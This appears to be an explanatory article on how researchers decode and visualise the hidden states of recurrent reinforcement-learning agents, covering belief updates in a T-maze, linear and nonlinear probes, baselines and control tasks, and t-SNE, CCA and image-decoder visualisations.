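# What Recurrent Agents Represent About Their Environment: Decoding and Visualising Hidden States

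## What is there to find in a recurrent agent's hidden state?

A recurrent agent is a program that learns to act, usually by trial and error for a numerical reward, using a neural network with a memory. The memory is a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, that the network passes from each time step to the next. The agent can use something it saw forty steps ago if the hidden state still holds some trace of it. Training determines what each number stands for, and nobody chooses this in advance. To find out what an agent has retained about its surroundings, researchers therefore record the hidden state while the agent runs and try to work out its contents afterwards, much as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. They have done this with agents that remember cues, navigate, forage, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

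A decoder is a tool for studying hidden states. It can be any function that turns a hidden state into a picture or an estimate of something in the environment. What a decoder can find depends on how the hidden state comes about.

### The recurrent update

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation. The network combines it with the hidden state left over from the step before:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

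Here $x_t$ is the new input and $u$ is a function learned during training and fixed afterwards. Further layers turn $h_t$ into an action, which changes the environment and leads to the next observation. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, include the previous action in $x_t$ along with the observation. This is sensible because what a blank stretch of corridor means depends on whether the agent has just tried to move. The hidden state is thus a function of everything the agent has observed and done, and the network has no other source of new information about the world.

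In the simplest recurrent network, $u$ multiplies the old hidden state and the new input by learned weights, adds the two and squashes the result. Every step rewrites the whole vector, and old information tends to be lost. The long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state (which counts as part of the hidden state), and a set of gates. The gates are multipliers between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that control how much of the cell state to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, works similarly with one vector and fewer gates. A convolutional LSTM arranges its memory as a grid and computes each position from its neighbourhood, so each patch of memory continues to correspond to a patch of the image. This makes it much easier to examine what the network has stored about a particular square of a board.

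### Partial observability and belief

The environment state is the set of facts that determine what happens next, whether or not the agent can observe them. When a single observation does not reveal the whole state, the environment is partially observable and memory becomes useful to the agent.

The T-maze is a standard small example. The agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down, and only the first observation indicates which. The environment state consists of the agent's position and the treasure's side. The version that Lambrechts and colleagues used has 102 non-terminal states when the corridor has length 50. The agent gains 4 points for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall.

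Call the full sequence of observations and actions so far the history. The belief is the probability distribution over environment states given that history. The history gets longer with every step; the belief does not, and the agent can update it without looking back. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

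where $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another and $O$ the probability of an observation in a given state. The sum over $T$ is a prediction: it carries the old belief forward through the action. The factor $O$ then corrects the prediction by favouring states that fit what the agent has just observed. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Prediction usually makes a belief less certain. Lambrechts and colleagues ran a second version of the maze in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3, whatever action it chose. Suppose the agent tries to step right from a known position in mid-corridor, and random moves are equally likely in all four directions. The belief then assigns probability 0.775 to the next cell, 0.15 to the same cell (from bumping into a wall) and 0.075 to the cell behind.

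The treasure never moves, so only the correction changes the belief about where it is. The cue in the published maze is exact, but this example assumes that it is right 80% of the time and that the treasure is equally likely to be up or down at the start. One "up" cue turns the even odds into 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and dividing by the total gives a belief of 0.80 in "up". A second, independent "up" cue gives 0.64 against 0.04, which raises the belief to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the second cue had been "down", both products would have been 0.16 and the belief would have returned to 0.50. Each cue multiplies or divides the odds of "up" by four, so the belief depends only on the number of "up" cues minus the number of "down" cues, which a network could in principle carry in a single unit.

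A recurrent network might learn to represent something like the belief because the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the best reward an agent can expect after any history depends only on the belief that history produces. An agent that kept the belief could therefore discard the rest of the history. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that the belief update and the recurrent update have the same form, since each takes an old summary, an action and an observation and returns a new summary.

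This makes a belief natural to look for, but it doesn't show that training produces one. The agent may not need the full belief. Once the last cue is in, the best move at the crossroads is "up" whether the probability of "up" is 0.80 or 0.94, so a network that only has to pick an action could round the belief to one bit. A network that has to estimate the value of each action must keep the two probabilities distinct. If a wrong turn is worth nothing, turning up is worth 3.2 points on average after one "up" cue and 3.76 after two.

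### State, belief, record, prospect

A hidden state might encode the current environment state, a belief about that state, a record of the past, or future states. These are easy to confuse, partly because some of them coincide in simple environments. In the maze with an exact cue and reliable movement, the belief assigns probability one to the true state, so a decoder's output can't show which of the two it has decoded.

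When cues are noisy, the agent's belief about the treasure's side can differ from the true side. Two episodes with the same cues and the same actions leave the same hidden state, even if the treasure is up in one and down in the other. So no decoder, however powerful, can recover the treasure's side better than the belief allows. The best possible accuracy is 80% after one cue and still 80% after two, because both cues are right 64% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time, when a guess succeeds half the time. The second cue still adds information, because it separates episodes in which one side is 94% likely from episodes in which both sides are equally likely. The mutual information between cues and treasure, which measures how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from 0.28 to 0.46 bits. A decoder's accuracy at naming the correct side doesn't reflect this gain,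 so finding a belief requires comparing the hidden state with the calculated probabilities.

A record of the past is different from a belief. The cue sequences "up" and "up, down, up" lead to the same belief, 0.80. If a decoder can tell the two sequences apart from the hidden state, the network has kept information that the belief leaves out. That information may be unused, or it may serve a purpose the experimenter hasn't thought of.

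Future states are an unusual case because nothing in the present environment corresponds to them. When the agent is halfway down the corridor, its hidden state might already represent "at the crossroads, turning up". It might also represent an option that the network later discards, so that the state never occurs. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a parallel in rodents. Some researchers interpret the activity of place cells, neurons linked to particular locations, as imagined paths through a maze that the mouse has never taken. Researchers who compare internal activity only with the current surroundings will tend to dismiss such representations as noise.

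### Built-in and found world models

How surprising any of this would be depends on how the agent was built. A model-free agent learns to act for reward without a separate component that predicts the environment. If its hidden state contains the layout of a maze, the agent learned to represent that layout without being designed or directly trained to do so.

Other agents contain a world model by design, meaning an internal structure that can be used to predict the environment's transitions. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990) learns a model from real experience and plans with it. A more recent design, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), splits its internal state into a deterministic part and a random part, and *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes the random part as a compact belief. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning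 under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque hidden state with a labelled pair, an estimate and its uncertainty. Finding a belief in an agent built this way reveals little, though one can still test how good the belief is.

The boundary is not sharp. An auxiliary loss, an extra training objective such as predicting position or the next observation, can bring a model-free agent much closer to a model-based one. *SkyNet* (2026) starts from the model-based side with MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model. It treats MuZero's recurrent hidden state as an implicit belief and adds output layers that predict outcomes to shape that state.

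*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what "world model" means. Some people use the term for a compressed understanding of the present, and others for the ability to predict what happens next. The difference matters for decoding. A hidden state that encodes which side the treasure is on holds a fact about the environment, but it is not yet a world model, because that fact alone doesn't determine what would happen if the agent stepped left.

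### Three senses of "represents"

If a decoder recovers the treasure's side from a model-free agent's hidden state, we can still ask whether the network represents that side. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for representation: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding wrote them for language models, but they apply fairly easily to agents. Each condition requires more evidence than the one before.

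Information is the weakest of these. Harding tests for it with a probe, a decoder (usually linear) trained on activations recorded from the network with its weights frozen. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples compared with a sensible baseline, the activations contain information about that property.

Neuroscientists have often inferred that the brain represents whatever can be decoded from its activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because a classifier will exploit any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. They cite a brain-scanning study in which decoding reached 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex but only 65% in V5/MT+, the region that specialises in visual motion, and a similar result for motion direction itself. Some of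 this comes from the coarseness of brain scans, whereas researchers can record every unit of an artificial network exactly. The deeper problem remains, because information can be perfectly readable in a hidden state and never affect an action.

Information can be present in a hidden state but go unused, partly because of its format. As Baker, Lange and colleagues note, the retina carries information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Linear probes are usually justified on this basis, since the next layer could probably extract whatever a linear function can, but a successful probe doesn't show that the next layer does so.

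To show that an agent uses the information decoded from its hidden state, researchers need an intervention, an edit to the hidden state that tests whether behaviour changes as the decoded meaning predicts. Harding asks for an edit that removes the information about one property, leaves everything else alone, and damages performance in the expected way. If researchers erase the treasure's side from the maze agent's hidden state halfway down the corridor, the agent should still walk to the crossroads and then turn at random. If it starts bumping into walls, the edit has broken something else. An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged doesn't prove that the information is unused. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, require that removing a representation should block the behaviour it enables. A network that stored the treasure's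 side twice would fail that requirement if only one copy were removed at a time, even though it uses the information.

The strongest sense of "represent" adds the possibility of error. Baker, Lange and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses that flip the visual image, reaching left for an object on the right. The activity in that person's visual system is as informative about the object's position as anyone else's, so measuring that information doesn't reveal the mistake. The mistake shows only in how the rest of the system uses the activity. Harding therefore tests for error by editing the activations towards the truth and checking whether performance improves in the expected way. If both noisy cues point up and the treasure is down, the maze agent should turn the wrong way, and pushing its hidden state towards "down" should make it turn the right way. An agent with no information about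 the treasure isn't wrong about it in this sense, because it doesn't represent the treasure at all.

In that example, however, two misleading cues in a row occur in 4% of episodes, and the agent should then have a belief of 0.94 in the wrong side. The hidden state is wrong about where the treasure is, although it reflects the evidence correctly. If a different agent had a belief of 0.50 after two "up" cues, the update itself would be at fault. Philosophers disagree over whether an error due to bad luck with the environment counts as misrepresentation (Harding mentions a school of thought on which it mostly does not). Work on agents should therefore specify whether a claim of misrepresentation concerns the environment state or the belief.

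*Representation in large language models* (2025) defines representation by information and causal role, and drops the other conditions, including error. It argues that success and failure depend on the user of a representation as much as on its accuracy. A driver who holds a perfect map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while one who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. This seems correct as a point about definitions, but the repair test still counts as evidence. If an agent goes wrong, and editing only the decoded variable corrects the mistake without changing the rest of its behaviour, it is hard to argue that the decoder had found something the network ignores.

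## How is a probe trained, and what must it be compared with?

To train a probe, researchers run the trained agent with its weights frozen. At every time step, they save the hidden state $h_t$ and the true value $y_t$ of the variable they are looking for, such as the side the treasure is on. The simulator supplies this value even when the agent can't observe it. They then fit a simple function that predicts $y_t$ from $h_t$ on some of the episodes and score it on the others. Ruling out other explanations for a good score is harder than fitting the probe.

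### Fitting the probe and splitting the data

For a numerical variable such as position, the usual probe is ridge regression. It chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the recordings. If the hidden states and the targets both have mean zero, the solution is $w = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top y$, where each row of $H$ is one recorded hidden state. Ridge regression also works for a yes-or-no variable if the researcher codes the answers as +1 and −1 and takes the sign of the prediction.

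For a variable with several classes, logistic regression is more common. It gives each class $k$ its own weights and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the true class. Probes can be very small. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose memory holds 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. The probes chose among five classes and had no offset, so a probe that read one square at one layer had only 160 weights.

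Researchers have to split the recordings by episode, so that no episode is used for both fitting and scoring. Suppose someone records 100 episodes of 50 steps each, in mazes whose wall colours all differ. The agent remembers the wall colours but immediately forgets which side the treasure is on. The 5,000 recordings contain only 100 independent treasure sides, and a probe with 256 weights can usually fit any assignment of sides to 100 colours. It can learn that the treasure was up in the maze with the greenish walls, for example. If the test steps come from the same 100 episodes, the probe scores close to 100%. On new episodes it scores 50%, which correctly reflects that the agent has forgotten the side. Splitting by step also inflates scores for variables that change during an episode, such as the agent's position, because both the position and the hidden state are nearly identical at consecutive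 steps.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, fitted probes on 70% of episodes and scored them on the other 30%. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, split 128 episodes 75 to 25 and used only the fitting episodes to work out how to standardise the hidden states. Bush and colleagues fitted probes on 3,000 episodes from one set of Sokoban levels and scored them on 1,000 episodes from a different set, since two episodes on the same level share a layout. Researchers who use the scores to make a choice, such as which layer to probe, need a third set of episodes for that choice.

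### Linear and nonlinear probes

Ridge and logistic regression are both linear, so they can only take weighted sums of the units. Whether this is enough depends on the variable. Shchendrigin and colleagues built T-mazes in which the agent passes "runes" on its way to the junction. After an Invert rune, the agent has to turn the opposite way from the cue it saw at the start.

Suppose the hidden state stores the cue in one unit (+1 for right, −1 for left) and the rune in another (−1 if it has appeared, +1 if not). The required turn is then the product of the two numbers. No weighted sum gets all four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, ridge and logistic regression give both units a weight of zero and score at chance. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a probe with its own hidden layer, can compute the product and score 100%.

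The MLP's success shows that the hidden state contains everything needed to find the turn, but the MLP, rather than the agent, may have combined the two facts. A successful linear probe would be better evidence that the agent combined them, since a weighted sum of cue and rune can't give the turn. If a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or stored in another format. If an MLP also fails, the information is more likely to be missing, although the MLP may have had too little data.

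Allchin ran both kinds of probe on agents that partly control a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. In one of these tasks, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, a linear probe fell below Allchin's threshold for recovering the state. An MLP also fell below it on 103 of those 106, so a nonlinear format can explain very few of the failures.

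### What the score has to beat

An accuracy of 85% means little until we know how often the commonest answer is correct. If the treasure is up in 80% of episodes, a probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "up" already scores 80%. Allchin therefore reports recovery, the share of the available improvement over this majority baseline that the probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

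If a probe is 85% accurate and the majority class makes up 40% of the data, recovery is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If the majority class makes up 80%, the same accuracy gives a recovery of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A recovery of 1 is possible in Allchin's tasks because the symbols determine the state exactly. In the earlier maze with one noisy cue, even a perfect probe is right only 80% of the time, so recovery can't exceed 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

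Balanced accuracy deals with the same problem by averaging the share of correct answers within each class, so always giving the most common answer scores 50% when there are two classes. Bush and colleagues used macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the classes with equal weight. For each square, their probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with five possible answers: up, down, left, right or "never". "Never" is correct for many squares. If it were correct for 90% of them, a probe that always answered "never" would have 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.19.

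A probe may also succeed because the answer is visible in the current observation. At the first step of the T-maze the cue is in view, so decoding the treasure's side there is not evidence of memory. Training the same kind of probe on the raw observation tests for this. Halfway down a blank corridor, this baseline probe should score 50%, and any accuracy the hidden state adds must come from earlier steps. A stricter baseline uses the last few observations, to test whether the agent remembers anything older.

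In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the comparison has a slightly different purpose. Bush and colleagues used it to test whether the agent had worked out its future moves or the probe was working them out from the board. Probes on the agent's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. When the probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, the observation probes improved a lot, but the memory probes hardly improved. So the agent's memory for a square already seems to hold most of what the neighbouring squares could add about that square's future.

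Some of the information a probe finds may not come from training the network. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes past inputs into its hidden state, and a decoder can often recover them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give an example from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) was 97.2% and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's two trained LSTM layers, and 96.3% accurate on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. The trained layers may still hold the information in a more accessible form. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that probes did much better on trained networks than on untrained ones when the probes had few training examples.

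An untrained agent also behaves differently from a trained one and ends up in different places, so it is fairer to feed the untrained network the observations and actions recorded from the trained agent. Both probes then use the same episodes, and any difference between their results comes from the networks' weights.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were worried about a different error. As long as a representation preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A high score might then reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network represents. To measure this they introduced control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one each time the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has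 to memorise the labels word by word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first ELMo layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise much more. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

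For an agent, the control task must attach its random labels to something that recurs across episodes, as words recur across sentences. In a fixed maze, the researcher could give each cell a random label and keep it for every episode. Giving each episode its own random label wouldn't work, because no probe could predict the labels of new episodes and every probe would therefore look highly selective.

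Shuffling the true labels has the same limitation, but it is useful for finding leaks and errors in scoring. Shchendrigin and colleagues used it in a maze where each new corridor shows a new cue. Because consecutive cues might be correlated, they fitted a separate linear probe for each value of the current cue. The probes could still decode the previous corridor's cue with a balanced accuracy of 0.99. When they shuffled the previous cue's labels within each of those groups, accuracy fell to 0.48, about chance.

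Within a year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticised control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that any probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation (formally, its mutual information with the label). A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they think researchers should always use the best probe they can train. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language, and note that the ideal solver of a control task is just a lookup table.

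Their argument about information is correct, but it makes the amount of information a poor thing to measure. By the same reasoning, a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Even a random recurrent network with real-valued units could in principle give every history a different hidden state, and an unlimited decoder could then recover everything the agent had ever observed. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that future work focus on how easily a probe can extract the information. Researchers who claim that something is decodable therefore need to name the class of decoders.

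Another objection is that the control score, and therefore selectivity, depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang held that only the probe itself could learn random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that representations can themselves carry information that helps with random labels. Hewitt and Liang's own figures fit this. The same type of linear probe scored about 76% on the control task with the untrained LSTM, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second, presumably because word identity becomes harder to extract.

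*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a code length, roughly the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the representations. A probe that memorises needs a long description, so the code length also reflects the probe's complexity. Across ten probe settings, accuracy varied but code length stayed stable. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with the alternative controls of Pimentel and colleagues on English, French and Spanish, and found that the two largely agreed on which probes to prefer, so the dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Control tasks are still standard, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give them their own section in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods.

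### Where to probe, and on which episodes

An agent may have several internal states to probe. Shchendrigin and colleagues designed an agent called ALER that adds a separate ten-slot memory to an LSTM. At each step the LSTM's output $h_t$ retrieves a vector from the slots, a learned gate blends the two, and the action layers receive only the blend. The agent then writes new content to the slots. When a new cue appeared, a probe on the slots decoded it with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 just before the write and 0.99 just after.

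The way the hidden state encodes a variable can also change with circumstances. A probe fitted on $h_t$ in corridors of length 20 to decode the previous corridor's cue scored 0.52 in corridors of length 50. A probe refitted at length 50 scored 0.98. The LSTM still carried the old cue, but anyone who tested only the original probe would have concluded that it didn't.

The most demanding of the rune T-mazes adds two runes to Invert: one cancels the next rune and another repeats the last one. By the count of Shchendrigin and colleagues, solving it for every possible sequence of runes takes ten distinct memory states. Linear probes at the junction gave these balanced accuracies for the required turn:

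| Place probed | All episodes | Successful episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM output $h_t$ | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Vector about to be written to the slots | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Vector retrieved from the slots | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Blend passed to the action layers | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The baseline for decoding the required turn should be 0.58 rather than chance (0.50). Each rune appears with probability 0.8, in random order, so the required turn matches the original cue in 58% of episodes. A probe can decode the original cue from the LSTM output almost perfectly (0.98), so a probe for the turn could score 0.58 without finding any trace of the runes. The blend's score of 0.64 is weak compared with that baseline.

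Yet the same agents turned the right way in nearly all of 300 other episodes in this maze. If they did as well in the probed episodes, the blend must have contained enough information to determine the correct turn, because the action layers received no other input. Those layers are nonlinear and were trained for millions of steps, while each linear probe was trained on about 96 episodes. The low score would then reflect the limits of the probe rather than information missing from the blend.

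The rise from 0.70 to 0.87 also needs careful interpretation, because on a successful episode the required turn is by definition the turn the agent took. When only those episodes are kept, a probe can score well by decoding the agent's next action instead of information about the maze. If an agent picked a side at random and stored the choice in its hidden state, a probe for the required turn would score 0.50 on all its episodes and 1.00 on the successful half, even though its hidden state would contain no information about the maze.

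A probe's score depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on which episodes are kept, because that behaviour determines which states the probe encounters. In one of Allchin's tasks, the automaton tracks the remainder when a binary number is divided by five. Recovery was 0.48 on the agent's own episodes and 0.26 on episodes generated by random play. A skilled agent visits some states more often than others, and a probe can exploit that imbalance. Random play removes the imbalance but also puts the network in situations its own policy would rarely produce, so it makes sense to report both figures.

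It isn't clear why the choice of episodes mattered so much for the rune maze. If the agents succeeded as often as they did elsewhere, discarding failures would have removed almost nothing, and the two columns should nearly match. If they failed more often, their success rate in the probed episodes is important, but it is missing. Shchendrigin and colleagues don't report how many episodes they discarded, and with only about 32 scoring episodes per agent, a few could move the result by several points.

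## How can a hidden state be turned into a picture?

Researchers can only use a probe to test for a variable they have already thought of, so pictures are useful earlier, when they don't yet know what an agent remembers. They can plot the hidden state's values over time or show many hidden states as points on a plane. They can also train a decoder to draw the scene around the agent, which produces the most striking pictures but also the easiest to misread.

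### Activations over time

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents an interactive display for agents with memory in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game Doom. The agent has a 90-degree view of a 3D arena and must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order. Taking an item too early ends the episode. The agent's GRU has a hidden state of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, and an episode lasts up to 525 steps.

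The main display in DRLViz is a heat map with a row for each unit and a column for each time step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange and values near zero are grey. Below it, on the same time axis, DRLViz plots the agent's action probabilities and facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view. The user can drag one of these curves over the heat map to look for rows that change with it, while replaying what the agent saw.

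The rows start in no meaningful order, so the user sorts them. DRLViz can rank units by total absolute activation, by total change from step to step, or by how much a unit's average activation differs inside and outside a chosen interval. The user then keeps a few rows that seem tied to some behaviour and follows them into other episodes. The rankings are only rough guides, because a unit that stayed at 0.9 in every episode would rank near the top for activation but carry no information.

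Three researchers with experience of training such agents each spent 35 minutes exploring this one. One of them had designed the agent and its task and had helped to build DRLViz. They mostly found units that looked like flags. One researcher noticed a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards, which suggested that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. But in another episode, which began with no armour in view, the unit started out grey. The researcher then dropped that label and decided that the unit responded to armour of either colour and to whether the agent had collected the green armour.

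All three researchers concluded that the agent remembers which items it has collected but not where it has seen the others. One researcher also concluded that the agent's memory did not contain a dead end, because the agent entered it twice. This inference is weaker, since the agent could have remembered the dead end and failed to use the memory. Jaunet and colleagues treat such observations as hypotheses to test outside the tool. The researchers rated a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states as the most useful view. They found it hard to zoom in on a few rows without losing sight of the ones they wanted.

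Jaunet and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs its whole memory. They took an agent with 512 units, trained on a simpler task of collecting health packs, and set all but the 256 most active units to zero. Over 100 episodes it survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with the full memory, and collected about 38 health packs either way. This agent can therefore do without many of its units, but the result doesn't show that the most active units are the important ones, because the test didn't include a random half or the less active half for comparison. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) also found a sparse memory in a much larger agent, where small subnetworks store the memory and act on it.

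### Hidden states on a plane

The projection in DRLViz uses t-SNE, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. It tries to place hidden states near each other on the plane if they are near each other in the original space. For each hidden state $h_i$, it first turns distances into similarities:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

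The user chooses an effective number of neighbours, and t-SNE sets each point's width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about that many. It then averages the similarity of $i$ to $j$ and that of $j$ to $i$ to get one similarity $p_{ij}$ per pair. On the plane, the similarity $q_{ij}$ of two points is proportional to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)$. t-SNE starts from an initial layout and moves the points to reduce $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

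This sum mainly penalises placing true neighbours far apart, so groups of neighbours tend to stay together, but the distances between groups mean little. If $\sigma_i$ is 1, two hidden states that are 10 apart have a similarity proportional to $e^{-50}$, and two that are 100 apart have one proportional to $e^{-5000}$. Both are practically zero, so almost nothing pushes the second pair ten times further apart on the plane. The size of a cluster also means little, because $\sigma_i$ shrinks where points are dense and grows where they are sparse. A tight group and a loose group with equally many points can therefore cover similar areas. The axes have no meaning, and a different starting layout or number of neighbours can rearrange the groups or split one in two.

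Clusters in recordings of agents are also hard to interpret because consecutive hidden states are usually similar, so steps from one episode can cluster just because they are close in time. One of the researchers who tried DRLViz selected a cluster of consecutive steps, from the start of an episode to the first sight of the green armour, and interpreted it as the goal of finding that armour. The evidence would be stronger if the same phase of many episodes fell into one cluster, and if an untrained network given the same observations and actions produced no such cluster.

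Unlike t-SNE, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses labels. Given hidden states $h$ and environment features $y$, it finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise the correlation between $a \cdot h$ and $b \cdot y$. It then finds a second pair of weights whose projections are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Plotting the first two projections of $h$ gives a picture.

CCA is in effect a linear probe that also chooses which combination of features to predict, so it can overfit like any other probe. With 128 units, 500 independent frames and a single feature of random noise, the fitted $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) averages 128/499, or about 0.26, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The plot therefore also needs to show episodes held out from the fit. CCA typically rescales every projection to the same variance, so a feature that accounts for little of the hidden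 state's variation takes up as much of the plot as one that accounts for most of it.

Suau, He and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such plots for an agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In their agent, a feedforward network processes the current observation, while a parallel recurrent network receives only the part worth remembering. In the CCA plot, the recurrent network's hidden states formed four clusters, one for each direction the ball could travel. Any successful linear decoding of four directions would produce such clusters, so they don't show that the memory has four discrete states.

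The feedforward output rose with the number of bricks destroyed. Suau and colleagues conclude that the memory handles the ball's velocity and the feedforward network handles the bricks. To establish that division, they would also need to test the memory for information about the bricks and the feedforward output for information about velocity.

### Drawing what the agent can't see

Suau and colleagues also trained an image decoder for an agent that controls the traffic lights at an intersection. The agent sees only the cars inside a box around the intersection. Cars that leave the box can drive round a loop and reappear 32 steps later, and the lights take six seconds to change, so the agent does better if it anticipates cars it can't yet see. In the version with hand-picked inputs, the recurrent network receives four bits per step, which encode whether there are cars at four places on the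 road.

After training the agent, Suau and colleagues recorded its activations together with images of the full game screen. They trained a decoder to draw the full screen from the recurrent memory and the feedforward encoding of the current observation. The decoder produced a fair reconstruction of the whole screen, including roads outside the box, although the agent had never been trained to reconstruct anything.

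The decoder could draw the cars inside the box from the current observation. It needed the memory to draw the cars outside the box, unless it just drew them where cars usually are. Example frames and a video can't show how often it did that. Measuring it would require scoring the decoder on only the cars outside the box, then comparing that score with the score of a decoder that receives only the feedforward encoding.

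Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the memory holds the cars' positions. The memory might record only that a car left 12 steps ago, and the decoder could learn how far a car travels in 12 steps and draw it at that distance. The same doubt applies to floor plans decoded from the memory of navigation agents.

### Agents with their own image decoder

Some agents learn to draw as part of their training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version of Dreamer, an agent built around a recurrent state-space model. Its world model draws a frame in three steps:

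$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Dreamer's recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the current image $x_t$ to produce a random code $z_t$, and the decoder uses $h_t$ and $z_t$ to draw a reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$. The training loss includes $-\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, so training to improve the reconstruction adjusts the encoder and the recurrent network as well as the decoder. It is therefore unsurprising that the scene can be drawn from Dreamer's state.

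To predict future frames, Dreamer replaces $z_t$ with an estimate computed from $h_t$ alone. Given five images and a list of actions, it predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. Only predicted frames like these test memory, because $z_t$ normally depends on the current image and the decoder may need only $z_t$ to reconstruct it.

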